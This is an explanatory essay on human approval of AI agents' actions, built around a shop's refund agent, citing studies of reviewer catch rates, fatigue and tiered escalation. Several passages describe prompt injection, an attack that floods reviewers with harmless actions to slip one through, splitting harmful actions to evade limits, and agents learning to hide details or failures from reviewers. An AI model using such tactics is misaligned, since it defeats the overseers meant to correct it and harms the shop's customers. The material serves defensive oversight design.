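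Hostile instructions also break the assumption. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a customer's message with an instruction to send the refund to a different card. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attack can affect several terms at once by making harmful actions more likely, hiding the traces that would allow recovery, and extending the agent's reach. In their simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the terms' separate averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. The shop should therefore estimate the harm from attacks separately from the harm from ordinary mistakes.

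Autonomy matters here because a person who approves each action may notice an odd card number, but the choice of AI model matters too. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents in July 2026. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when it ran with full access, and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. Against Anthropic's newest models at the time, they succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts with no checks and in none with Anthropic's automated reviewer. No person approved actions in any of these set-ups, so the differences come from the models and the automated checks.

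The last risk is unclear responsibility. Safin and Balta observe that as agents act more independently, the chain between a decision and a human decision-maker grows longer and harder to follow. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and ends up with an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have denied the agent the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a person's consent, so each can blame the others. Responsibility is not a term in the formula, but it affects the formula's terms over time, because a company that never pays for a loss has little reason to prevent the next one.

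The clerk's name is on every large refund, so the shop may blame her for approving a false claim that she had 18 seconds to judge.

### Risks that grow as approvals multiply

Reviewers catch fewer faults when they are fatigued. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, the share of changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. The changes had not become smaller, and the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell. These results are consistent with reviewers paying less attention, but the reviewers may also have learned which changes they could trust, and approval rates alone don't measure how many faults they missed.

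An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated an attack that hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions. The simulation used a formula in place of a human reviewer, and people may tire faster or slower.

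False reassurance affects terms other than the catch rate. A manager who believes that the clerk checks every large refund may see no need for a payment cap or a one-day delay, so S rises and m falls. The approval screen can encourage this belief without giving the clerk the information she needs to check the refund. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, so the user has to guess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

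Users may also switch the checks off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 file-damage reports. This does not show how risky the setting is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble.

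Suppose careful reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see. If they see all ten, two get through. If a quarter of the harmful actions occur in sessions with the checks off, g falls to 75% and four get through. So a policy that requires approval for everything can allow twice the harm its author expects, even if the people who follow it review carefully.

### Does risk always rise with autonomy?

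Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that ceding more control to an agent increases the risk to people. They reviewed agent products and earlier research, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that it increases the risk for nine of these values, including safety, security, privacy and accuracy, and saw both risks and benefits for the other five, including efficiency and equity. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

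"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often agents cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues also use "fully autonomous" more narrowly than "human-out-of-the-loop", applying it only to systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. A refund agent that pays every claim without approval, but only through the shop's payment tool, would rank one level lower on their scale. The position in the paper's title therefore does not cover removing the approval step from such an agent, though its general claim about ceding control does.

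*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues against full autonomy, and *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) calls the rush towards it premature and criticises the assumption that less human involvement is always better.

The formula supports the general claim when reviewers are good and nothing else changes. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions, removing the reviewers raises the number of harmful actions that get through from two to ten. If they catch 13.6%, the number rises only from 8.64 to 10. Mitchell and colleagues give an example of good review from 1980, when computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people exposed the error by comparing different warning systems. Those people had evidence from outside the faulty system, unlike a clerk who sees only the refund agent's summary of a claim.

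The claim is also strong when more autonomy brings wider permissions. An agent that writes and runs its own code can take actions that its developer never listed, so both p and S may rise as people lose control. But more autonomy does not have to bring wider permissions. The agent that only looks up delivery dates can do little damage, even with no person involved.

Giving an agent more autonomy can reduce risk if something better replaces the person. In the worked example, replacing tired approvers with an automated reviewer cuts the harmful actions that get through from 8.64 to 1.1. Anthropic reports a difference in the same direction among real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This is weaker evidence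 than a controlled trial because users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and flagged sessions cannot show how common harm is overall. Anthropic says the automated reviewer is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The formula also omits the harm that waiting can cause, as with the stolen gift card. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rules out having a person approve each action wherever a decision must be made faster than a competent person can review it.

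An intermediate level of autonomy is sometimes better than either extreme. Turan modelled a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until reaching 20%. When the system sent all 125 actions in the test set to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. If it had sent none, all the dangerous actions would have got through. Most of the actions in the set were dangerous, so these percentages don't carry over to ordinary work, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue.

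The cost of review can also make it cheapest to review only some actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the expected cost per action as r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa), where a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the baseline harm expected from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. Suppose a review costs $1 and β is 1.5. If h is 30 cents, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. That share falls to 8% if h is 80 cents, and to zero if h is above $1. When h is 30 cents, partial review is only slightly cheaper than no review, with an expected cost of 73 cents per action compared with 75 cents. Full review would cost $1 per action.

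This calculation assumes that review catches every error. If reviewers catch 13.6% and errors do not spread, a $1 review is worth its cost only when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds about $7.35. In the worked example that harm is 40 cents, so the shop would spend $10,000 on approvals to prevent $544 of harm. It could still be worthwhile to review only the actions that are most likely to cause harm, or whose harm would be most costly.

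A middle position can also be worse than either extreme, but only if something besides g and c changes. Adding review on its own never increases the harm in the formula, because 1 − g·c is never more than 1. The trouble starts when a shop adds a reviewer and relaxes another safeguard. Take three invented settings, each with the same ten harmful actions:

| Setting | Calculation | Harmful actions that take full effect |
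|---|---|---|
| Careful staff approve everything and catch 80% | 10 × (1 − 0.8) | 2 |
| Nobody approves anything, but the shop holds each payment for a day and cancels 80% of the bad ones | 10 × (1 − 0.8) | 2 |
| A clerk sees half of the harmful actions and catches half of those; the shop pays at once and recovers 10% of the rest | 10 × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.1) | 6.75 |

In the third setting, the clerk stops 2.5 harmful actions, but the shop loses more than three times as much as in either of the other settings because it dropped the one-day hold and relied on her approval instead.

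## What people catch when every action needs their approval

If a shop makes its clerk approve every refund, its protection depends on the share of bad refunds the clerk catches. The catch rates in the worked example, 13.6% for people and 89% for an automated reviewer, come from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic announced at the same time that automated review would replace most approval prompts by default in its coding agent, Claude Code.

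### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the organisers changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

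Only 143 testers refused the command, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures in this table.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

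If the testers had checked only what the automated reviewer let through, and had behaved the same way, they would have stopped six of the 116 remaining commands, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. So having a person check what an automated reviewer lets through may add very little, unless that person reviews much more carefully than these testers did.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the testers' misses, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

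The experiment resembles ordinary work in that the dangerous prompt was rare and nobody had told the testers to look for it. With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. But the testers had little to lose, and may reasonably have assumed that no command in a test environment could do much harm. A clerk who would have to explain a missing $400 might be more careful. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, or whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point. If its timing wasn't random, the people who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results to justify a change to it.

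The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog the next day that he "absolutely" accepted that automated review beats constant approval requests. He pointed out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the automated reviewer missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported. This is some reason for caution about the 89% catch rate, but it doesn't improve the figure for human reviewers.

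### Prompts approved, plans rejected

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, up from the 93% it reported in March 2026. The high rate alone is little evidence of how carefully people review, because if one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

A better clue is that the same agent's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so they are evidently willing to say no when they have an opinion. They know what they want from a plan, but they may not know what a particular command will do. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm.

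Anthropic compared flagged sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automated review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. The two percentages include only harm at severity 7 or higher, but manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

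The result also depends on which sessions the safety systems flag. If they flag more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's percentage falls even if its agents do just as much damage. Anthropic does not report how often people agreed with the model's grades. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the reviewers.

### Higher catch rates in other studies

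No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment. In the nearest independent comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

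The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and approved 94.1% of the ones the task required. Their answers depended heavily on the action: 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some of this is a difference of opinion about what counts as overreach. Excluding the airport call, participants blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

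Yan also tested fewer interruptions. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so fewer prompts brought no visible improvement. But the whole study took about 11 minutes, which left participants little time to become fatigued.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied finished work instead of single actions. Thirty-six people each did six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect, and in two others the checks exposed the defect.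 Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common the bad items were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding agent's commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that had passed its checks | Hidden defects in two of six tasks | 39% |
| Yan | A personal assistant's actions | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
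| Wauters | A coding agent's commands, in a game | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

The catch rate was lowest where bad items were rarest, perhaps because people look harder when they expect trouble. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. But if a shop tests its clerk on claims of which a third are false, it should expect her to catch a smaller share in everyday work, where false claims are rarer.

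Suspicious reviewers also block safe commands. In Wauters's game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players refused 45% of the time when asked to approve a routine command that clears out old build files. They were best at spotting obvious destruction, such as a command to delete everything on the disk, and missed only 11.7% of those threats. Commands that read stored passwords and similar files look much less alarming, and players missed 35% of them. A refund to the wrong card is closer to this second kind of threat.

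### Why reviewers miss things

Mitchell and colleagues attribute some of the misses to two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to agree with a suggestion seen before forming one's own view. For example, a clerk who opens a claim and reads "refund in full, $400" already has an answer in mind when she looks at the photograph of the tank.

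Experts also tend to accept an agent's choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists used a coding agent to analyse data and recommend whether to expand or end a programme. Four steps in the analysis each had two defensible options, and the agent argued for one chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

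Both options were defensible, so this trial measured deference rather than error. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, an effect this large suggests that asking reviewers whether they made up their own minds is a poor way to check whether they did. Asking how sure they are may be no better. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants failed to fix a hidden defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

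Reviewers often lack the information they need to decide whether to approve an action. *Shall We Approve?* describes a command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. The same command, run for the same user request, is harmless in one workspace and harmful in another, so reviewers can't tell the two cases apart from the command alone. Showing more information may not be enough, though. In Wauters's game, the threat players missed most often was a script with a routine name that sent data to an outside server. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed what the script did.

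Many reviewers are also trying to finish their own work. A developer using a coding agent wants the program done, and each refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a double role, in which one person pursues a goal through the agent while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the point of being faster. In the paper's survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure that leaves out anyone who didn't notice or admit the change.

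People who carefully review an agent's finished work don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so even a careful code review would not reveal the harm.

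Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A survey can't show why the gap exists, but this one suggests that just telling a shop's clerks about fraud probably won't help much.

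The volume of output also limits what people can catch. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents can always produce more, but the people reviewing their work have limited time.

### Does overseeing wear down the ability to oversee?

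Mitchell and colleagues go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning about operators' declining skill and attention, a problem she called the irony of automation. The cases that still need a person are the rare and difficult ones, and by the time they arise, the operator is badly prepared for them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which heavy AI users showed weaker skills, less critical thinking and lower vigilance. They also worry that beginners may never learn the job well enough to judge an agent's work.

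They then describe how training could make this worse. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, so when a tired reviewer approves a fluent plan without checking it, the developer's system records a success. Training on such records favours confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, so the next reviewer checks even less, even if nobody intends this. If the refund agent's vendor trains it on the clerk's approvals, the agent may learn to leave out that a customer has already claimed three times this year, because the clerk approves claims more readily without that detail. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its reviewer won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts.

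There is better evidence that people catch less over hours than that they lose skill over years. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often handed work to agents were as good at fixing hidden defects as people who rarely did, but 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference. The training loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential", is a plausible hypothesis.

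They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a long plan that is already under way. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can work out how people cope with them. People may still adapt, since these arguments only show why it might be hard. But if experience with agents taught people to oversee them, Dissanayake and colleagues' frequent users should have done better than they did.

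Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But an explanation only works if a tired reader pays attention to it, and it may itself be wrong or anchor the reader's judgment. Better tools also can't fix a shift that is too long. In one of the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

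The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that they no longer need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this, and that existing rules require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences will achieve it, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less vigilant. It would be harder to answer the weaker objection that an automated reviewer can replace a person if it catches more than the person does, as one did in Anthropic's experiment.

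### Helping reviewers catch more

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to support reviewers, some for developers to build and some for deployers to organise. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, and there is little direct evidence of how well they work with agents.

To reduce anchoring, the reviewer can decide before seeing the agent's proposal. The clerk would read the customer's message, look at the photograph and enter an amount before the screen showed the agent's $400. This would also record how often she and the agent disagree. She may still change her answer if the agent argues against it. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's lean made participants 53 percentage points more likely to switch from a side they had already taken. So the shop should keep the clerk's first answer and look at the cases where she changed it. Deciding first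 also takes time, so it is practical for 40 large refunds a day but not for 6,000 tool calls.

In batch review, the agent completes a sensible unit of work and presents all the changes together. A clerk who sees a whole order at once can notice two $200 refunds for the same coffee machine, each of which would look normal alone. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a display of exactly what had changed were less likely to approve four risky types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to passwords, though those developers may just be more careful people. More than half of the respondents also found large changes hard to review, so batches should stay small. The agent must also wait for the review before paying anyone.

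Rotation, breaks and shorter shifts are meant to counter fatigue. Testers caught 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, which suggests that these measures could help. But even fresh testers missed 83%, so the measures would achieve little alone. A business whose reviewers start the day with a low catch rate also has to change what they see or how long they have to review it.

The double role calls for a different remedy, which is to separate the person who approves an action from the person who benefits from it. Mitchell and colleagues also want deployers to drop targets that reward volume. Although the refund clerk is not the customer, she gains from every approval if her bonus depends on how many claims she closes. Nobody seems to have tested separation with AI agents. Its drawback is that someone outside the task may not know whether an action belongs in it, so the overseer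 needs to know the work well. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

Because there is so little evidence, a deployer who tries any of this should measure the result. The most direct way is to plant false claims and count how many the clerk refuses, as long as the payment system blocks any that she approves. Ten false claims are too few for a precise answer. If she refuses four of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. If she refuses 20 out of 50, the range narrows to 26% to 55%. Planting many false claims also makes them more common than usual, which may make her more alert and raise her catch rate above its normal level.

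Planted errors might also make the clerk more attentive if the shop tells her when she misses one, but the effect may not last. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence at best.

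Review time is an easier signal to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer when cases become more complex. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Timing reviews is also easy to defeat, because a clerk who knows the shop is timing her can leave each claim open for three minutes and then approve it unread.

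## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

The refund clerk has two hours a day for reviews, enough to give 40 requests three minutes each. The agent takes 6,000 actions a day, so someone must decide which ones to escalate (pass to a person for a decision). Leaving that choice to the agent alone is risky. In a March 2026 filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) pointed out that whether an action is consequential often depends on details of the deployment that the model can't see. The shop's manager can see those details and can go through the agent's list of actions one at a time.

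### Four things to rate

Whether an action should wait for a person depends first on how hard the action and its consequences are to undo. An agent's decision to mark a product as faulty can be reversed in seconds, but the refunds it pays because of that mark can't be reversed that quickly. Liu and colleagues' reversibility scale also takes consequences into account, since its worst score covers cascading effects as well as actions that nobody can undo.

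The next factor is the action's reach, meaning how much money, how many people or how many records it affects. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) suggests measuring stakes by the money at risk, the number of outsiders affected and the exposure to regulators. It keeps stakes separate from reversibility because a high-stakes action can be easier to reverse than a low-stakes one. For example, a shop can cancel a large order but may never fully withdraw a trivial public post.

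It also matters whether an action has effects outside the organisation. Once an email, payment or parcel has gone out, the shop needs someone else's cooperation to get it back. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex can read and edit files and run commands inside its working folder by default, but must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Software can enforce a boundary like this without judging whether the action is wise.

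The last thing to rate is how clearly the user asked for the action. Anthropic gives the example of an agent told to delete the past month's emails and those from a particular sender. The user may have meant only the emails that meet both conditions, and an agent that deletes every email meeting either one will delete far more. Codex's optional automated reviewer allows a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no rule forbids it. But a clear request may still come from the wrong person, such as a thief who asks for a coffee machine to be sent to a new address.

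A simple rule combines the four ratings. An action runs without a report if it is easy to undo, affects one order or customer, stays inside the shop and is plainly part of the task. It waits for approval if it is hard to undo and either has wide effects or is based on a request the shop can't be sure of. Every other action runs, and a person gets a report. Nobody has tested this exact rule, though each of its parts appears in schemes that companies or researchers have proposed.

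### The refund agent's actions in three groups

Suppose that five of the agent's 780 daily record updates change the stock record for a whole product, and the rest each change a single order. The rule then sorts the agent's actions like this:

| Group | Action | Times a day | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Read order and customer records | 3,000 | Changes nothing |
| Run | Update one order | 775 | The shop can correct it in seconds |
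| Run and report | Email the customer | 1,500 | The shop can't take it back, but it goes to one person, who wrote first |
| Run and report | Refund $200 or less | 500 | Hard to recover, but small and requested |
| Run and report | Issue a goodwill voucher | 110 | Nobody asked for it, but the shop can cancel it until the customer spends it |
| Run and report | Block an account for suspected fraud | 20 | Easy to reverse, and a delay lets a thief keep spending |
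| Wait for approval | Refund more than $200 | 40 | Hard to recover, and large |
| Wait for approval | Change the delivery address for a replacement | 50 | Hard to undo once the parcel leaves, and the request may not come from the customer |
| Wait for approval | Change the stock record for a whole product | 5 | Affects every later refund for that product |

Under the vendor's settings, a second AI model approved address changes, and account blocks waited up to an hour for the clerk. Under the rule, the clerk approves address changes, and account blocks no longer wait for her. The rule sends her 95 actions a day, or 1.6% of the total, which would take four and three-quarter hours at three minutes each.

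If the shop can't spare that time, it can make some actions easier to undo. Bahidika recommends staging changes so that someone can still discard them. The warehouse could hold any parcel with a new address until the evening while the agent writes to the customer using their old contact details. Address changes would then move to the middle group, leaving 45 approvals a day.

The $200 limit also needs a justification. A refund is worth holding for review if its amount, multiplied by the share of claims that are false and the share of false claims the clerk catches, exceeds the cost of the review. If 2% of claims are false, the clerk catches half of them, and a review takes three minutes of her time at a cost of $1, the limit should be $100. If she catches only 13.6%, it should be about $370.

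The middle group contains 2,130 actions a day, and nobody will read a report that lists them all. Perplexity's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), another filing to NIST, proposes periodic summaries of the actions an agent took, the risks involved and the policy decisions behind them. The shop's summary might give the day's total refunds, the customers who received the most, and every blocked account, though the human is still out of the loop for this whole group.

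Sorting actions one at a time misses harm that builds up across several, as when the agent splits a $400 refund into two payments. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends it out in 25 small uploads. Bahidika proposes keeping running totals for each session and escalating the next action once a total passes a limit or the sequence matches a known pattern. Bahidika has not tested this, but the shop can build a simple version by applying its $200 limit to each order instead of each payment.

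Some actions belong in none of the three groups. The refund agent should not be able to raise its own refund limit, even with the clerk's approval, because one careless approval would remove the need for all later ones. Bahidika would either forbid an agent to change its own oversight settings or require more than one person to authorise the change.

### How many requests one reviewer can handle

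Whether 95 approvals a day are too many depends on how quickly the clerk tires. Turan models this with a formula for the reviewer's reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action put in front of her:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is her capacity, the number she can do before she starts to tire. With C = 25, her reliability is 1 at 25 reviews. At 50 reviews, 25 past her capacity, it is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. At 65 it reaches 0.2, the formula's minimum.

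If the shop's clerk followed this curve and started fresh each morning, her reliability over 95 reviews would average about 57%. Two clerks who split the work would average about 89%. A single clerk could also review the most serious requests first, when her reliability on this curve is highest.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. They ranged from harmless commands that look alarming to destructive ones in disguise. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, then set a cost for each kind of mistake:

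| Label | Cost if the action runs unreviewed | Cost if the system escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

These costs strongly favour escalation. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, escalating it costs 1, while letting it run has an expected cost of 50 times the chance that it should be blocked. Escalation therefore has the lower expected cost whenever that chance is above 2%. The system scored each action's risk with fixed rules and an AI model, but on such hard cases the scores were rarely good enough to rule out a 2% chance, so the policy with the lowest cost was to escalate almost everything. Turan acknowledges that a lower ratio than 50 to 1 would have allowed more actions to run.

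The cost table takes no account of fatigue. When Turan added the tiring reviewer and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through, escalating everything did worse than escalating less at all three capacities tested:

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
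| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating less does not help by itself, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops a fifth of the danger she sees. It helps when the system keeps safe actions out of the queue, so that the dangerous ones reach her sooner. Skipping reviews without a good way of choosing which ones to skip can make things worse. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue and the system skipped 36% of all actions at random, then by the formula, about 59% of the danger would get through, compared with 52% if she reviewed everything.

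These results come from a simulation on 125 labelled actions, with no human reviewers and a fatigue curve not fitted to real people. The simulated reviewers also make no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan accepts that real reviewers would let through more dangerous actions than the table shows. The model is a good reason to keep harmless requests away from a reviewer, but a shop shouldn't use it to decide how many requests she reviews each day.

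### People disagree about what is risky

Sorting actions into groups is harder if people can't agree on which ones are risky. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

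For example, if pairs of raters agreed 70% of the time and chance alone would give 37.5%, kappa would be 0.325 / 0.625 = 0.52, which counts as moderate agreement.

The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer was the outlier, calling 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. A person would need to check 38 actions if the shop's policy followed the pragmatic reviewer and 80 if it followed the cautious one. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have an average reliability of about 95% with 38 actions and about 65% with 80.

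Turan's instructions gave the three reviewers different temperaments, which caused some of their disagreement, and real colleagues might agree more or less. But much of the disagreement was about how much risk to tolerate, which more careful labelling can't settle. A shop could ask the clerk, the manager and someone from finance to sort the agent's actions separately and then compare their lists. Where the lists differ, the manager has to choose how much risk the shop will accept, and should write down the reason.

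Bahidika's scheme offers a ready-made starting point, with four tiers for individual actions:

| Tier | What the scheme requires | Example from customer service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, auto | A log and periodic audits | Look up an order |
| 2, notify | A notice at once, with time for the user to revoke the action | Send a templated reply |
| 3, approve | A person's approval first | Issue a refund |
| 4, forbid | A ban, or authorisation by several people | Modify a legal agreement |

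Tier 2 is stricter than "run and report" because the user must have time to stop the action. Tier 3 is stricter still for the shop. If every refund had to wait for the clerk, the clerk would have 540 to review each day, which is 27 hours of work. Bahidika offers the examples as defaults for deployers to adjust, and elsewhere describes a retailer whose agent may issue refunds up to a small limit.

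The scheme has some evidence behind it, but little of it helps with this choice. Bahidika applied the tiers to 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, using existing ratings of each system's autonomy and the harm that occurred. Tier 1 had 121 cases, tier 2 had nine, tier 3 had six and tier 4 had 41. Agreement on the tier between pairs of raters ranged from 0.58 to 0.77, higher than among Turan's three reviewers. But the raters knew how each case had ended, while a deployer has to judge an action before it happens. Only 15 cases fell in tiers 2 and 3, so the results are of very little help in deciding when to notify a person and when to ask for approval.

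The 41 cases in tier 4 were those in which tangible harm occurred. Bahidika argues that the scheme would most plausibly have helped in 26 of them, where the system had medium or high autonomy. The other 15 involved low autonomy, which Bahidika defines as a person approving each consequential action. The scheme's rules put these 15 in tier 4, but Bahidika discusses them as if they were in tier 2, so it is unclear what oversight they would have received. Still, they suggest that serious harm can occur even when a person approves each consequential action. The catalogue covers many kinds of AI going back to 1983, so the proportions may differ for agents.

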